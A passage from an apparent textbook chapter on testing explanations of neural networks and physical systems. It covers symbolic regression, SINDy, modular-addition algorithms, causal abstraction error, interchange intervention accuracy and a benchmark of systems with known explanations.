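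## Checking whether a compact formula fits

Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², is short, predicts well, and describes a real dependence of force on mass and distance. Researchers often hope that any compact formula that fits a system's behaviour also describes a real dependence, but the programs that search for such formulas score them only on how closely they fit and how short they are.

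### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a formula of a fixed form and adjusts its numbers. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The investigator chooses building blocks such as +, ×, sin and log, and a program looks for the expression f that minimises

(average error of f on the data) + λ × (complexity of f)

Complexity is usually the number of terms or operators, and λ sets how much an extra one must reduce the error to be worth including. As Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) explain in *ERBench*, the number of possible expressions grows at least exponentially with the number of operators, so a program can try them all only if the formula is very short. Most programs sample expressions instead. PySR, one of the best known, keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly recombines parts of those that fit best.

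Suppose an investigator gives such a program recorded values of x, m and y from the three-variable system. At least three formulas fit y perfectly:

- y = 3x + 2
- y = 1.5m + 0.5
- y = x + m + 1

The formulas each have five symbols, counting operators, variables and numbers, so they tie on length. If the program penalizes numbers more than other symbols, it ranks the third formula first, since that formula contains only one number. But when x is 1 and m is set to 7, the third formula predicts 9 and the system gives 5.

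### Formulas for rates of change

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, looks for equations that describe how a system changes over time. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced it in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Record the system's state at many moments and estimate how fast each variable is changing.
2. List candidate terms, such as x, y, xy and x²y.
3. Use regression to express each rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms.
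4. Set the smallest weights to zero, refit the rest, and repeat until only a few terms remain.

For x rabbits and y foxes, the result might be dx/dt = 0.5x − 0.02xy, which suggests that rabbits breed and foxes eat them. SINDy can find only equations built from the candidate terms.

SINDy can also choose the wrong terms if the recordings cover too few conditions. Suppose a point circles the origin according to dx/dt = y(x² + y²) and dy/dt = −x(x² + y²). If every recording has a radius of 1, then x² + y² is always 1, and SINDy returns the shorter equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, which fit the recordings exactly. But a point that starts at a radius of 2 circles four times as fast as these equations predict.

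Méloux and colleagues adapted SINDy to score existing explanations. They run the explanation for one step from each recorded state and compare the predicted change with the actual change. The score depends on how large the prediction errors, or residuals, are relative to the actual changes. Equations that predict every next step exactly get a perfect score, whether or not they describe the mechanism. Restarting from the recorded state each time also prevents small errors from building up. Méloux and colleagues implemented this score for a predator-prey simulation, so their benchmark provides little direct evidence about symbolic fit in other systems.

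### Good fits and correct formulas

Benchmarks with known formulas show how often a search finds the right one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas and gave six methods only data points from them. They counted a formula as recovered if it differed from the true one only by a constant offset or a constant factor, so y = 3x + 1 would count as a recovery of y = 3x + 2. Even so, PySR recovered only 29% of the formulas and a program called gplearn 5%. The other four methods, including plain linear regression, recovered none. In a separate test on physics formulas, PySR almost always recovered formulas with one to three operators and almost never those with more than 13. All the programs ran with their default settings, so tuning might improve these results.

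In *SymbolicArena*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored 15 methods on 50 tasks, with separate scores for fit and for recovery of the true formula. The fit score runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so reducing the error tenfold adds about 7 points. A formula scores 100 for recovery if the language model Claude Opus 5 judges it equivalent to the true one, and otherwise up to 50 for similarity. Because of this partial credit, the recovery scores are not the percentage of formulas recovered.

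| Method | Fit on data like the training data | Fit on data from outside that range | Match with the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | 77.9 | 73.4 | 42.2 |
| PySR | 70.3 | 66.3 | 44.6 |
| FePySR | 59.8 | 55.5 | 48.1 |
| E2ESR | 57.1 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| DSO | 38.6 | 34.1 | 43.2 |

iMCTS fitted the data best of all 15 methods, but DSO came slightly closer to the true formulas with about half the fit score.

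The two benchmarks can score the same formula very differently. In one run, the true formula was sin(x₁) + sin(x₂²), and PySR found the same expression plus about 0.00000001. SymbolicArena gave this 49 points out of 100, whereas ERBench would count it as a recovery. Counting it as a recovery seems more sensible here, although ERBench's rule would also accept an offset of a million.

### Five laws of gravity from one network

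In these benchmarks a correct formula exists, but an investigator who fits a formula to a neural network doesn't know whether the network's behaviour has a compact description. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, when they tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

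They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. They trained it on data from 9,000 two-body systems and on two moments from each of the 1,000 test systems. Finally, they used PySR to search for a formula that expressed the transformer's predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance r. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they called galaxies.

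| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance. As a control, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true state of each system and predicted the force from the two most similar states in the training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law.

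The transformer's accuracy on orbits therefore did not mean it would apply Newton's law to forces. Refitting on more than one sample was also useful, because a single sample would have given the researchers one odd formula that someone might have tried to interpret.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than this experiment supports. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the network was computing the same function throughout. A more cautious reading is that no formula of the permitted kind describes that function well. PySR could use expressions up to size 20, and it returns its best candidate even if every candidate fits badly.

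The formulas also describe what the transformer did after further training, which may differ from how it predicted orbits. But a separate test that used no formulas supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' true states. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were similar.

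The researchers found a similar result in the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

### Transformers that represent force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer failed and trained their own with three changes.

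Liu and colleagues' first change was to use continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of 0.86, which shows that the network had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances reliably.

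That caused small errors to accumulate as the network built on its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training, made the network much more robust.

The third change was to vary how many past positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

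and the acceleration depends on the force at the current position. The researchers then used linear probes to look for the force, and for the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit, in the network's internal states. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a context of 100 positions seems to have used Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the past orbit and continuing it. The network with a context of two positions represented force much more precisely, as a Newtonian calculation would require. Networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have favoured the Keplerian one.

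These results show that a transformer can represent gravitational force if its design favours doing so. They don't contradict those of Vafa and colleagues, who used a different network and tested its predictions of force after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset, in which every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so they did not test how force depends on the sun's mass. They also used probes rather than intervening on the network, and did not extract a formula.

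They speculate that a Newtonian network would generalize better to situations unlike its training data. One way to test this would be to push the planet mid-orbit. A network that used only the last two positions should adjust within two steps, but one that fitted an ellipse to 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits.

### Two formulas for modular addition

Researchers also fit formulas directly to a network's internal activity. A well-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It represented each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Its score for each possible answer c closely fitted a sum of terms of the form

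cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is one of the frequencies. Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The researchers did not rely on the fit alone. When they removed the components at these frequencies, the network failed, but removing the other frequencies did no harm.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then reported that networks can solve this task with different algorithms. In both algorithms, the network places the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" algorithm, it adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their sines and cosines, which leads to the formula above. In the "pizza" algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two points and doubles that midpoint's angle. Its scores then follow

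|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is near the centre of the circle. The network compensates by using several frequencies, since points that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

A formula for the wrong algorithm can fit well. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its scores. An investigator who tried only the clock formula might attribute the other 19% to noise.

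Changing the internal representation would separate the idealised algorithms more clearly. Suppose a is at 0° and b is at 60°, so the correct answer is at 60°, and the investigator moves a's point to twice its distance from the centre. In the clock algorithm, this doubles the scores but leaves the highest-scoring answer at 60°. In the pizza algorithm, it pulls the midpoint towards a, which moves the highest-scoring answer to about 38°.

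Later work has questioned whether the clock and the pizza are two separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each cluster of neurons narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. Members of the same group then studied the geometry of the representations and concluded that the two network designs associated with the clock and the pizza learn equivalent ones. The first claim is compatible with two different formulas, because one high-level model can be a valid abstraction of networks that differ in detail. The second claim challenges the original distinction more directly.

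### Evidence beyond a good fit

A formula is more credible if the search finds it again in new samples. If the search finds different formulas in different samples, as it did with the five laws of gravity, that is a strong warning. Finding the same formula each time is weaker evidence, because every sample of ordinary data from the three-variable system fits y = x + m + 1.

Extrapolation is a harder test. In an example from Kahlmeyer and colleagues, a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling matched those data closely but predicted later temperatures below that of the room. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) recommends testing formulas over wide, physically meaningful ranges, because a wrong one may fit well over a narrow range. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) uses low extrapolation error as a practical proxy for having found the true formula.

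How well extrapolation tests a formula depends on where the investigator extrapolates. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that slight noise makes x² and x² + log x indistinguishable at large x. At x = 1,000, the logarithm adds only about 7 to a million, but at x = 0.1 the two formulas give 0.01 and −2.29. The best place to test is therefore where the candidate formulas disagree, which may not be far from the original data.

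In SymbolicArena, the rankings of the 15 methods by fit inside and outside the training range had a correlation of 0.98, so testing outside the range added little to testing inside it. Both rankings correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with the ranking by recovery. These figures compare methods rather than individual formulas, so testing outside the range may still show that a particular formula is wrong.

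Neither test shows which variables respond to which. The ideal gas law, PV ∝ T, relates pressure, volume and temperature without specifying a cause. Méloux and colleagues ran three tests of it on a simulated gas of interacting particles, each time fixing two of the quantities and letting the third adjust. At low density, the causal abstraction error was between 0.02 and 0.04 in all three. The chain's formula, y = 1.5m + 0.5, fails this kind of test.

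The researchers also checked whether the test could identify the correct form of the law. They replaced T with T^α and varied α from 0.5 to 1.5, setting volume and temperature and comparing the resulting pressures. The error was close to zero at α = 1, and rose to about 0.7 at α = 0.5 and 0.42 at α = 1.5. Ordinary regression on the same runs would probably have found the same exponent, since the researchers had already varied the temperature. Intervention matters more for a variable such as m, which otherwise always changes with x.

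A formula that fits under some conditions can fail under others. As the researchers increased the density of the simulated gas, the particles interacted more and the error of the ideal gas law rose steadily. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate at higher densities, but both equations failed above a density of 0.45 in the simulation's units.

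## Testing an explanation by intervening on it

The causal abstraction error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues used to test the gas laws, turns the consistency condition into a procedure with a limited number of interventions:

1. Fix the abstraction map. State which low-level variables belong to each high-level variable, which are internal relays, and which are unmapped.
2. Choose which of the explanation's variables to set, sometimes one and sometimes several at once.
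3. Draw a value for each of them.
4. Find a low-level state that the map translates into those values.
5. Run the system and the explanation with the matching interventions.
6. Translate the system's results and compare them with the explanation's predictions for all mapped variables, not only the output.
7. In some runs, also disturb the unmapped variables. The explanation's prediction stays the same, because it treats them as irrelevant.
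8. Average the differences.

Setting several variables at once can expose errors that single interventions miss. Suppose a network stores the same bit in three units and outputs the majority value. Changing any one unit doesn't change the output, so the explanation that the units have no effect passes every single-variable test. Changing two units together reverses the output.

### The causal abstraction error

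In the notation of the consistency condition,

CAE = E[D(τ(L(do(μ))), H(do(ν)))]

Here ν = τ(μ) is the explanation's counterpart of the low-level intervention μ, and D measures the distance between the system's translated result and the explanation's prediction. E averages over interventions and any inputs or noise they leave free. When μ also disturbs unmapped variables, that part of μ has no counterpart in ν.

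The chain explanation of the three-variable system is an example. Méloux and colleagues randomly choose how many variables to set, with each number equally likely, then which variables, then their values. Let x take the values 0 to 3, m the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and y the values 2, 5, 8 and 11. The chain always gets x and m right, so D can be the absolute difference in y.

| Variables set | Share of interventions | Average error in y | Contribution to CAE |
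|---|---|---|---|
| m alone | 1/9 | 3.75 | 0.42 |
| x and m | 1/9 | 3.75 | 0.42 |
| x alone | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| y, alone or with one other variable | 3/9 | 0 | 0 |
| x, m and y | 3/9 | 0 | 0 |
| All interventions | 1 | | 0.83 |

The correct explanation has a CAE of 0. Two thirds of the interventions set y, so they cannot reveal an error in y. If the investigator set only x and m, the chain's CAE would rise to 2.81. CAE values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same sampling scheme.

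The faithfulness test works in the same way. In the earlier version of the system, an unmapped variable r, normally 0, adds to y. Suppose half of the interventions also shift r by −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance. One intervention in three does not fix y, and r then changes y by 2/3 on average, so the CAE of the otherwise correct explanation rises from 0 to 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.11.

Méloux and colleagues shift integers by −1, 0 or 1, add Gaussian noise to continuous variables, and redraw Boolean variables at random. The kind of disturbance matters because, in the system with a backup path through a and b, always giving both the same value would reveal nothing. In most of the systems in their benchmark, there is nothing to disturb because the map either covers every variable or declares the rest internal.

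They also prove a bound on the error of an explanation that has several levels. If someone explains a network by a circuit and the circuit by an algorithm, the algorithm's CAE as an explanation of the network is at most the sum of the CAEs of those two explanations. The proof requires that the interventions at the different levels match and that D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

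### Sampling from the top down or the bottom up

The procedure above is top-down: the investigator draws ν and then picks μ at random from the low-level interventions that translate into ν. In the bottom-up version, the investigator draws μ directly and translates it into ν. If every intervention has some chance of being drawn, the explanations that score zero are the same in both versions, but other scores can differ.

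Suppose a low-level variable takes the values 0 to 9, and the map translates 9 into "high" and everything else into "low". Top-down sampling sets the variable to high half the time, and bottom-up sampling does so a tenth of the time. An explanation that is wrong by 1 whenever the variable is high has a CAE of 0.5 under top-down sampling and 0.1 under bottom-up sampling. If the error instead occurs only when the low-level value is 3, the CAE is 0.06 under top-down sampling and still 0.1 under bottom-up sampling.

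Méloux and colleagues found differences of this kind in a simulated gene network. When they reversed the explanation's rule, top-down sampling gave the reversed explanation a higher error. When they added noise to the network's outputs, bottom-up sampling gave a higher error even to the valid explanation, because it drew values close to the threshold between two high-level states. Bottom-up sampling therefore needed more interventions to tell valid explanations from invalid ones.

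Top-down sampling has its own difficulty in step 4. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, warn that treating all matching low-level states as equally likely may be physically meaningless. For example, a total cholesterol of 200 could in principle be all LDL or all HDL, but no patient has either composition. The remedy is to specify, as part of the map, which low-level interventions stand for each high-level one.

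### Interchange interventions

For a large network, it may be unclear which activations count as "m = 7". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying a state from another run. The investigator runs the network on a source input and records the state of the neurons that supposedly represent m. Then the investigator runs the network on a base input, replaces the state of those neurons with the recorded one, and lets the run finish. The investigator does the same with m in the explanation and compares the explanation's output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the two outputs match.

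If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 3, the interchange is the same as do(m = 7), after which the system outputs 5 and the chain outputs 11. In general, the system's output depends on the base and the chain's output depends on the source, so the outputs match only if the base and source are the same. They are the same in 4 of the 16 pairs, so the chain's IIA is 25%.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example with a language model. The hypothesis is that part of the model's internal state records the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The base question lists four options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. In the source question, the fourth is correct. If the hypothesis is right, copying that part of the state from the source run into the base run should make the model answer A.

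An investigator can run every interchange intervention on a small network, but must sample them on a larger one. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand whose input is four shapes, each one of three kinds. This gives 81 possible inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and, for setting two variables at once, 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Their explanation passed the test on all of them.

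### What IIA leaves unchecked

Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA compares the network's output only with the answer that the explanation gives after the intervention, and never uses the explanation's variables, rules or causal diagram. They therefore replaced the explanation with a list of possible answers and a rule for which one an interchange should produce. With the same amount of data and training, their method located variables about as well as one that used a complete algorithm. Not needing the algorithm is convenient for finding where a network stores something, but it also means that a high IIA cannot confirm the algorithm's details.

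Suppose a system copies its input x to p, and copies p to both q and the output y. An explanation in which q comes directly from x is wrong, because changing p changes q. But q has no effect on y, so the explanation's output always matches the system's and IIA is 100%. The investigator can detect the error with CAE by comparing q as well as y.

In another of Méloux and colleagues' test cases, the system follows the rules m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. If the source is x = 2, the interchange sets m to 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, and both output 7. IIA is again 100%, but CAE detects the error if the map equates the two versions of m. Under a map that multiplies m by 1.5, the explanation would be valid, because the two versions of m would differ only in their units. The investigator therefore has to fix the map before the test.

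IIA doesn't test unmapped variables either. In the system with the extra variable r, every ordinary run leaves r at 0, and no interchange of m changes it. More generally, interchange interventions copy only states that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* shows that passing every interchange intervention is a weaker requirement than constructive abstraction, because the condition has to hold only for such states. This restriction means the investigator doesn't have to invent low-level states that could never occur, though copying from several sources can still create combinations that no input produces.

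IIA is an average, so it also doesn't show where an explanation fails. If an explanation works for any two inputs from a group containing 90% of all inputs, and for no other pairs, its IIA is 81%. An explanation that fails on a random 19% of pairs gets the same score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs in which the explanation works for every pair. Finding the 90% group would show that the first explanation is exactly right within it.

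### Average error and worst-case error

Zennaro and colleagues measure the mismatch for every choice of which high-level variables to set and which to observe, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence). They report the largest mismatch and mention averages as an alternative for other purposes.

The worst case is the safer standard when a single failure would do serious harm, but random sampling can't establish it. Under the sampling scheme above, the chain's largest error, 9, occurs in one intervention out of 36, so a sample of 30 has a 43% chance of missing it. The largest error in a sample shows only that the true maximum is at least that large. Finding the maximum requires testing every intervention or proving a bound.

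An average is easier to estimate than a worst case, which is why Méloux and colleagues chose it, but it can hide rare failures. As a compromise, Geiger and colleagues suggest that an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs for safety reasons, while errors on others matter less. An investigator can then report the worst case for the critical inputs, if there are few enough to test exhaustively, and an average for the rest.

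An explanation can have a worst-case error of zero and still be uninformative. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, a laboratory simplifies a model of smoking and lung cancer. One simplification relates smoking to a health index and has an error of about 0.385. Another has an error of zero because it has only one variable and so describes no causal relationships.

### How many interventions are enough

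The earlier rule of thumb was that catching an error on a fraction p of the interventions takes about 3/p random checks. The exact number for a 95% chance follows from the probability that n independent draws all miss the error, (1 − p)ⁿ:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of interventions that reveal the error | Interventions needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 30 interventions miss it |
|---|---|---|
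| 10% | 29 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 21% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |

Méloux and colleagues report that CAE can converge with as few as 30 interventions. That was enough to detect most of the faults they built into their test systems, although the gas simulation needed more. They judged whether a fault was detected by comparing the faulty explanation's scores with those of a correct explanation, which investigators normally don't have. Thirty interventions are a reasonable first check, but passing them is weak evidence against a fault that shows up 1% of the time.

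Méloux and colleagues also measured how much more testing it takes to detect a fault as the fault becomes rarer. They used Tracr, a compiler that converts a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct explanation is known exactly. For each number in a list, the program counted how many of the others were smaller. The wrong explanation ranked the first number highest instead of lowest whenever that number was the smallest in the list. In a list of length ℓ, this happens with probability 1/ℓ.

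For lists of length 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed for 95% detection grew roughly as they predicted, at 2.5ℓ. The formula above gives 5 for a list of 2 and 44 for a list of 15, and approaches 3ℓ for longer lists, so their rule slightly underestimates the number needed for the longer lists. The transformers were also larger for longer lists, so the experiment did not vary size and rarity separately. But a prediction based on rarity alone fitted the results well, which supports their conclusion that network size matters little.

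However, an explanation with more variables can take far more interventions to test. If an explanation has ten yes-or-no variables and is wrong for only one combination of all ten, an investigator who samples combinations at random needs about 3,070 interventions to detect the error. An investigator with a specific rival explanation can use far fewer by choosing interventions for which the two explanations predict different results, as Khanzadeh and colleagues do.

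### Error bounds that hold while sampling continues

Measuring the average error precisely often takes more interventions than finding a common fault. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a way to calculate how far an estimate might be from the true average. The investigator first states the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. IIA fits this format, and so does CAE if D can be divided by a known maximum.

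If the investigator fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true average lies within

√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the estimate. For 30 tests, this margin is 0.25, so an observed IIA of 95% would guarantee a true IIA of only about 70%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 tests.

This guarantee no longer holds if the investigator keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true average, however many tests the investigator runs. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, giving less to later ones. Its intervals are considerably wider, with a margin of 0.11 after 738 tests.

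A second version, based on betting, is usually much narrower. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The investigator can therefore rule out any value whose gambler reaches 20 dollars. This happens quickly when the scores vary little, as they do when nearly every test passes.

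Asiaee tried both versions on a network that classified handwritten digits. The explanations were simplified networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the activations of some retained units with their values on another image. The table compares the results when each unit had a 50% or 10% chance of being swapped. For the 10% case, it also gives the number of tests needed to certify an IIA of at least 90%.

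| How the simplified network was made | IIA, 50% swaps | IIA, 10% swaps | Tests needed, Hoeffding | Tests needed, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that varied most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeping units at random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

With 50% swaps, no simplified network came close to 90%. The same explanation can therefore have an IIA of 99% or 69%, depending on how drastic the interventions are. A precise bound on either figure gives no information about the other. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

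Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 language model, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. Asiaee restored a circuit's activations in a run on an altered sentence and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned. A circuit of 3 attention heads recovered 96.4% of that preference, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. With betting, it took 110 tests to certify that the smaller circuit recovered at least 90%, and 102 tests for the larger one. To check the method itself on the digit network, Asiaee looked at the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals still contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

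The method also allows an investigator to concentrate on interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail. To keep the estimate tied to the original distribution, each result is weighted by the intervention's probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the investigator's sampling. It is unclear whether this helps. In one comparison, showing that a poor explanation had an IIA below 70% took a median of 118 tests over five runs with sampling that learned from earlier failures, and 88 with ordinary random sampling. Certifying that a good explanation exceeded 90% took medians of 3,800 and 1,217 tests, respectively.

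None of these bounds accounts for selection among many candidates. An investigator who tries 100 abstraction maps and reports the best one has 100 chances to get a lucky score. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by 100, which makes the Hoeffding margin for a fixed number of tests about 50% wider.

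## Comparing the measures on systems whose explanation is known

To check whether a measure separates right explanations from wrong ones, researchers need systems whose right explanation they already know. They can't rely on people's judgement, because users often prefer a convincing explanation to an accurate one. Earlier benchmarks mostly scored other properties. SAEBench, for example, rates sparse autoencoders on how well they reconstruct a network's internal states and separate features, but an autoencoder can do both well without finding the network's mechanism. For a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, Méloux and colleagues collected ten systems that scientists or engineers already understand at two levels of detail.

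### Ten systems and 28 faults

For each system, the researchers wrote a low-level simulation, the accepted explanation, an abstraction map and several deliberately faulty versions.

| System | Low-level model | Accepted explanation | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Wrong exponent on temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra population equations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast |
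| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | Heat equation | Heat does not spread |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion coefficient ten times too large |
| Magnet | Atoms with interacting spins | Spins on a rigid grid (Ising model) | Interaction twice as strong |
| Compiled transformer | Network built by Tracr | Program that ranks three numbers | Reversed ranks |
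| Fly embryo | Genes in six cells | A signal from one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | The signal switches the gene off |
| Adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
| Half-adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors or logic gates | Logic gates or machine instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

The 6502, the processor in the Apple II computer, has descriptions at three levels (transistors, gates and instructions), so it supplies three pairs of models. With one pair from each of the other systems, the benchmark has twelve correct pairs. The researchers also introduced 28 faults. They altered the explanation in ten and the map in one. In the other 17 they altered the system, by adding noise, breaking a component or changing the conditions until the explanation no longer held.

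Nearly all of these faults change the outputs on ordinary inputs, so comparing outputs can reveal them. With OR in place of XOR, the half-adder's sum is wrong for one of the four input combinations, when both inputs are 1. The stuck bit in the processor turns 200 into 72. Random births in the predator-prey simulation do not affect the average population change, so measures based on averages tend not to reveal them, but comparing distributions can show the extra variation. The clear exception is the adder explanation with the reversed internal carry, which gets every sum right.

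### How the measures scored

The researchers used an error scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed on a valid explanation if it gave an error of at most 0.10, and on an invalid one if it gave an error of at least 0.15. The researchers also calculated each measure's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invalid explanation gets a higher error than a randomly chosen valid one. The causal abstraction measures had the highest AUROC and worked on the most systems.

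Many of the other measures did not apply to most of the benchmark. The five that compare behaviour over time, including the SINDy score, ran only on the predator-prey simulation. Another measure requires a finite list of inputs because it runs both models on every possible combination of them. Mallows' Cp requires a linear model and a well-defined noise level.

Other measures applied widely but rejected valid explanations. These were both bottleneck scores, the Sobol indices, and two measures of how much an explanation depends on its own parameters. One of the last two changes each parameter by 1%, the other sets each parameter to zero, and both measure how much the causal abstraction error (CAE) changes. But removing a parameter that matters should make a correct explanation much worse, so a large change in CAE is not a sign that the explanation is wrong.

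A third group of measures had reasonable precision, meaning that most of the explanations they flagged as invalid were invalid, but they missed many faults. The scaling may account for some of these misses. Méloux and colleagues converted R² into an error of (1 − R²)/2, so an explanation counts as invalid only if its R² is 0.7 or lower. In the three-variable system, the rule y = 3x + 1 gets every output wrong but has an R² of 0.91. Its error is 0.04, so it would pass as valid, although an investigator who looked at its predictions would reject it.

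The researchers also chose the two pass marks after seeing the results. The causal measures' lead doesn't rest on that choice alone, because the AUROC doesn't depend on pass marks. But the AUROC pools scores from different systems, so those scores need to be comparable, and the researchers say that complexity shift scores are not.

Some causal measures are also unsuitable as criteria. Behavioural causal consistency checks whether low-level states that the map treats as the same have the same effect. Total cholesterol would fail this check, because equal totals can affect the heart differently. But the check uses only the system and the map, not the explanation's rules, so reversing the rule for the fly genes would not change the result.

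The benchmark covers the five kinds of measure unevenly. It covers comparisons of outputs and distributions well. For representational similarity, the researchers' implementation notes describe probing but have no entry for RSA or Procrustes distance. Even probing tested little in several systems. For example, the gas simulation outputs pressure, volume and temperature directly, and the map passes them on unchanged, so the probe only had to recover a number from itself.

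### Six faults that the outputs do not reveal

The researchers then built six small experiments, each with a valid and an invalid explanation that cannot be told apart by their ordinary outputs. They calculated each measure 100 times for both explanations and used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of scores differed. None of the observational, functional or information-based measures consistently distinguished the valid explanation from the invalid one. The table gives the results for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and for CAE with and without the faithfulness test on unmapped variables.

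| Experiment | What is wrong | IIA | CAE without faithfulness test | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden confounder | An unmapped resource affects the prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 2. Backup path | Two unmapped variables can change the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Wrong intermediate variable | Two errors cancel out | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4. Spurious mediator | m does not affect y, but the explanation says it does | Detected | Detected | Detected |
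| 5. Unreachable states | The rule is wrong for a state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6. Wrong causal direction | m affects y, but the explanation says it does not | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In experiment 1, a resource r multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr, where γ is a constant. The usual population equations are correct while r stays at 0. If γ were 0.5, raising r to 1 would increase the final number of prey by 50%. In the valid version, γ is 0, so r has no effect. For the invalid version, CAE was near 0 without the faithfulness test and near 1 with it.

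Experiment 2 uses the backup path from the discussion of compression, where y = m OR (a XOR b). If the investigator redraws a and b at random, they differ from each other half the time. That difference changes y only when m is 0, so if m is 0 half the time, a quarter of the redraws reveal the path.

### Two errors that cancel out

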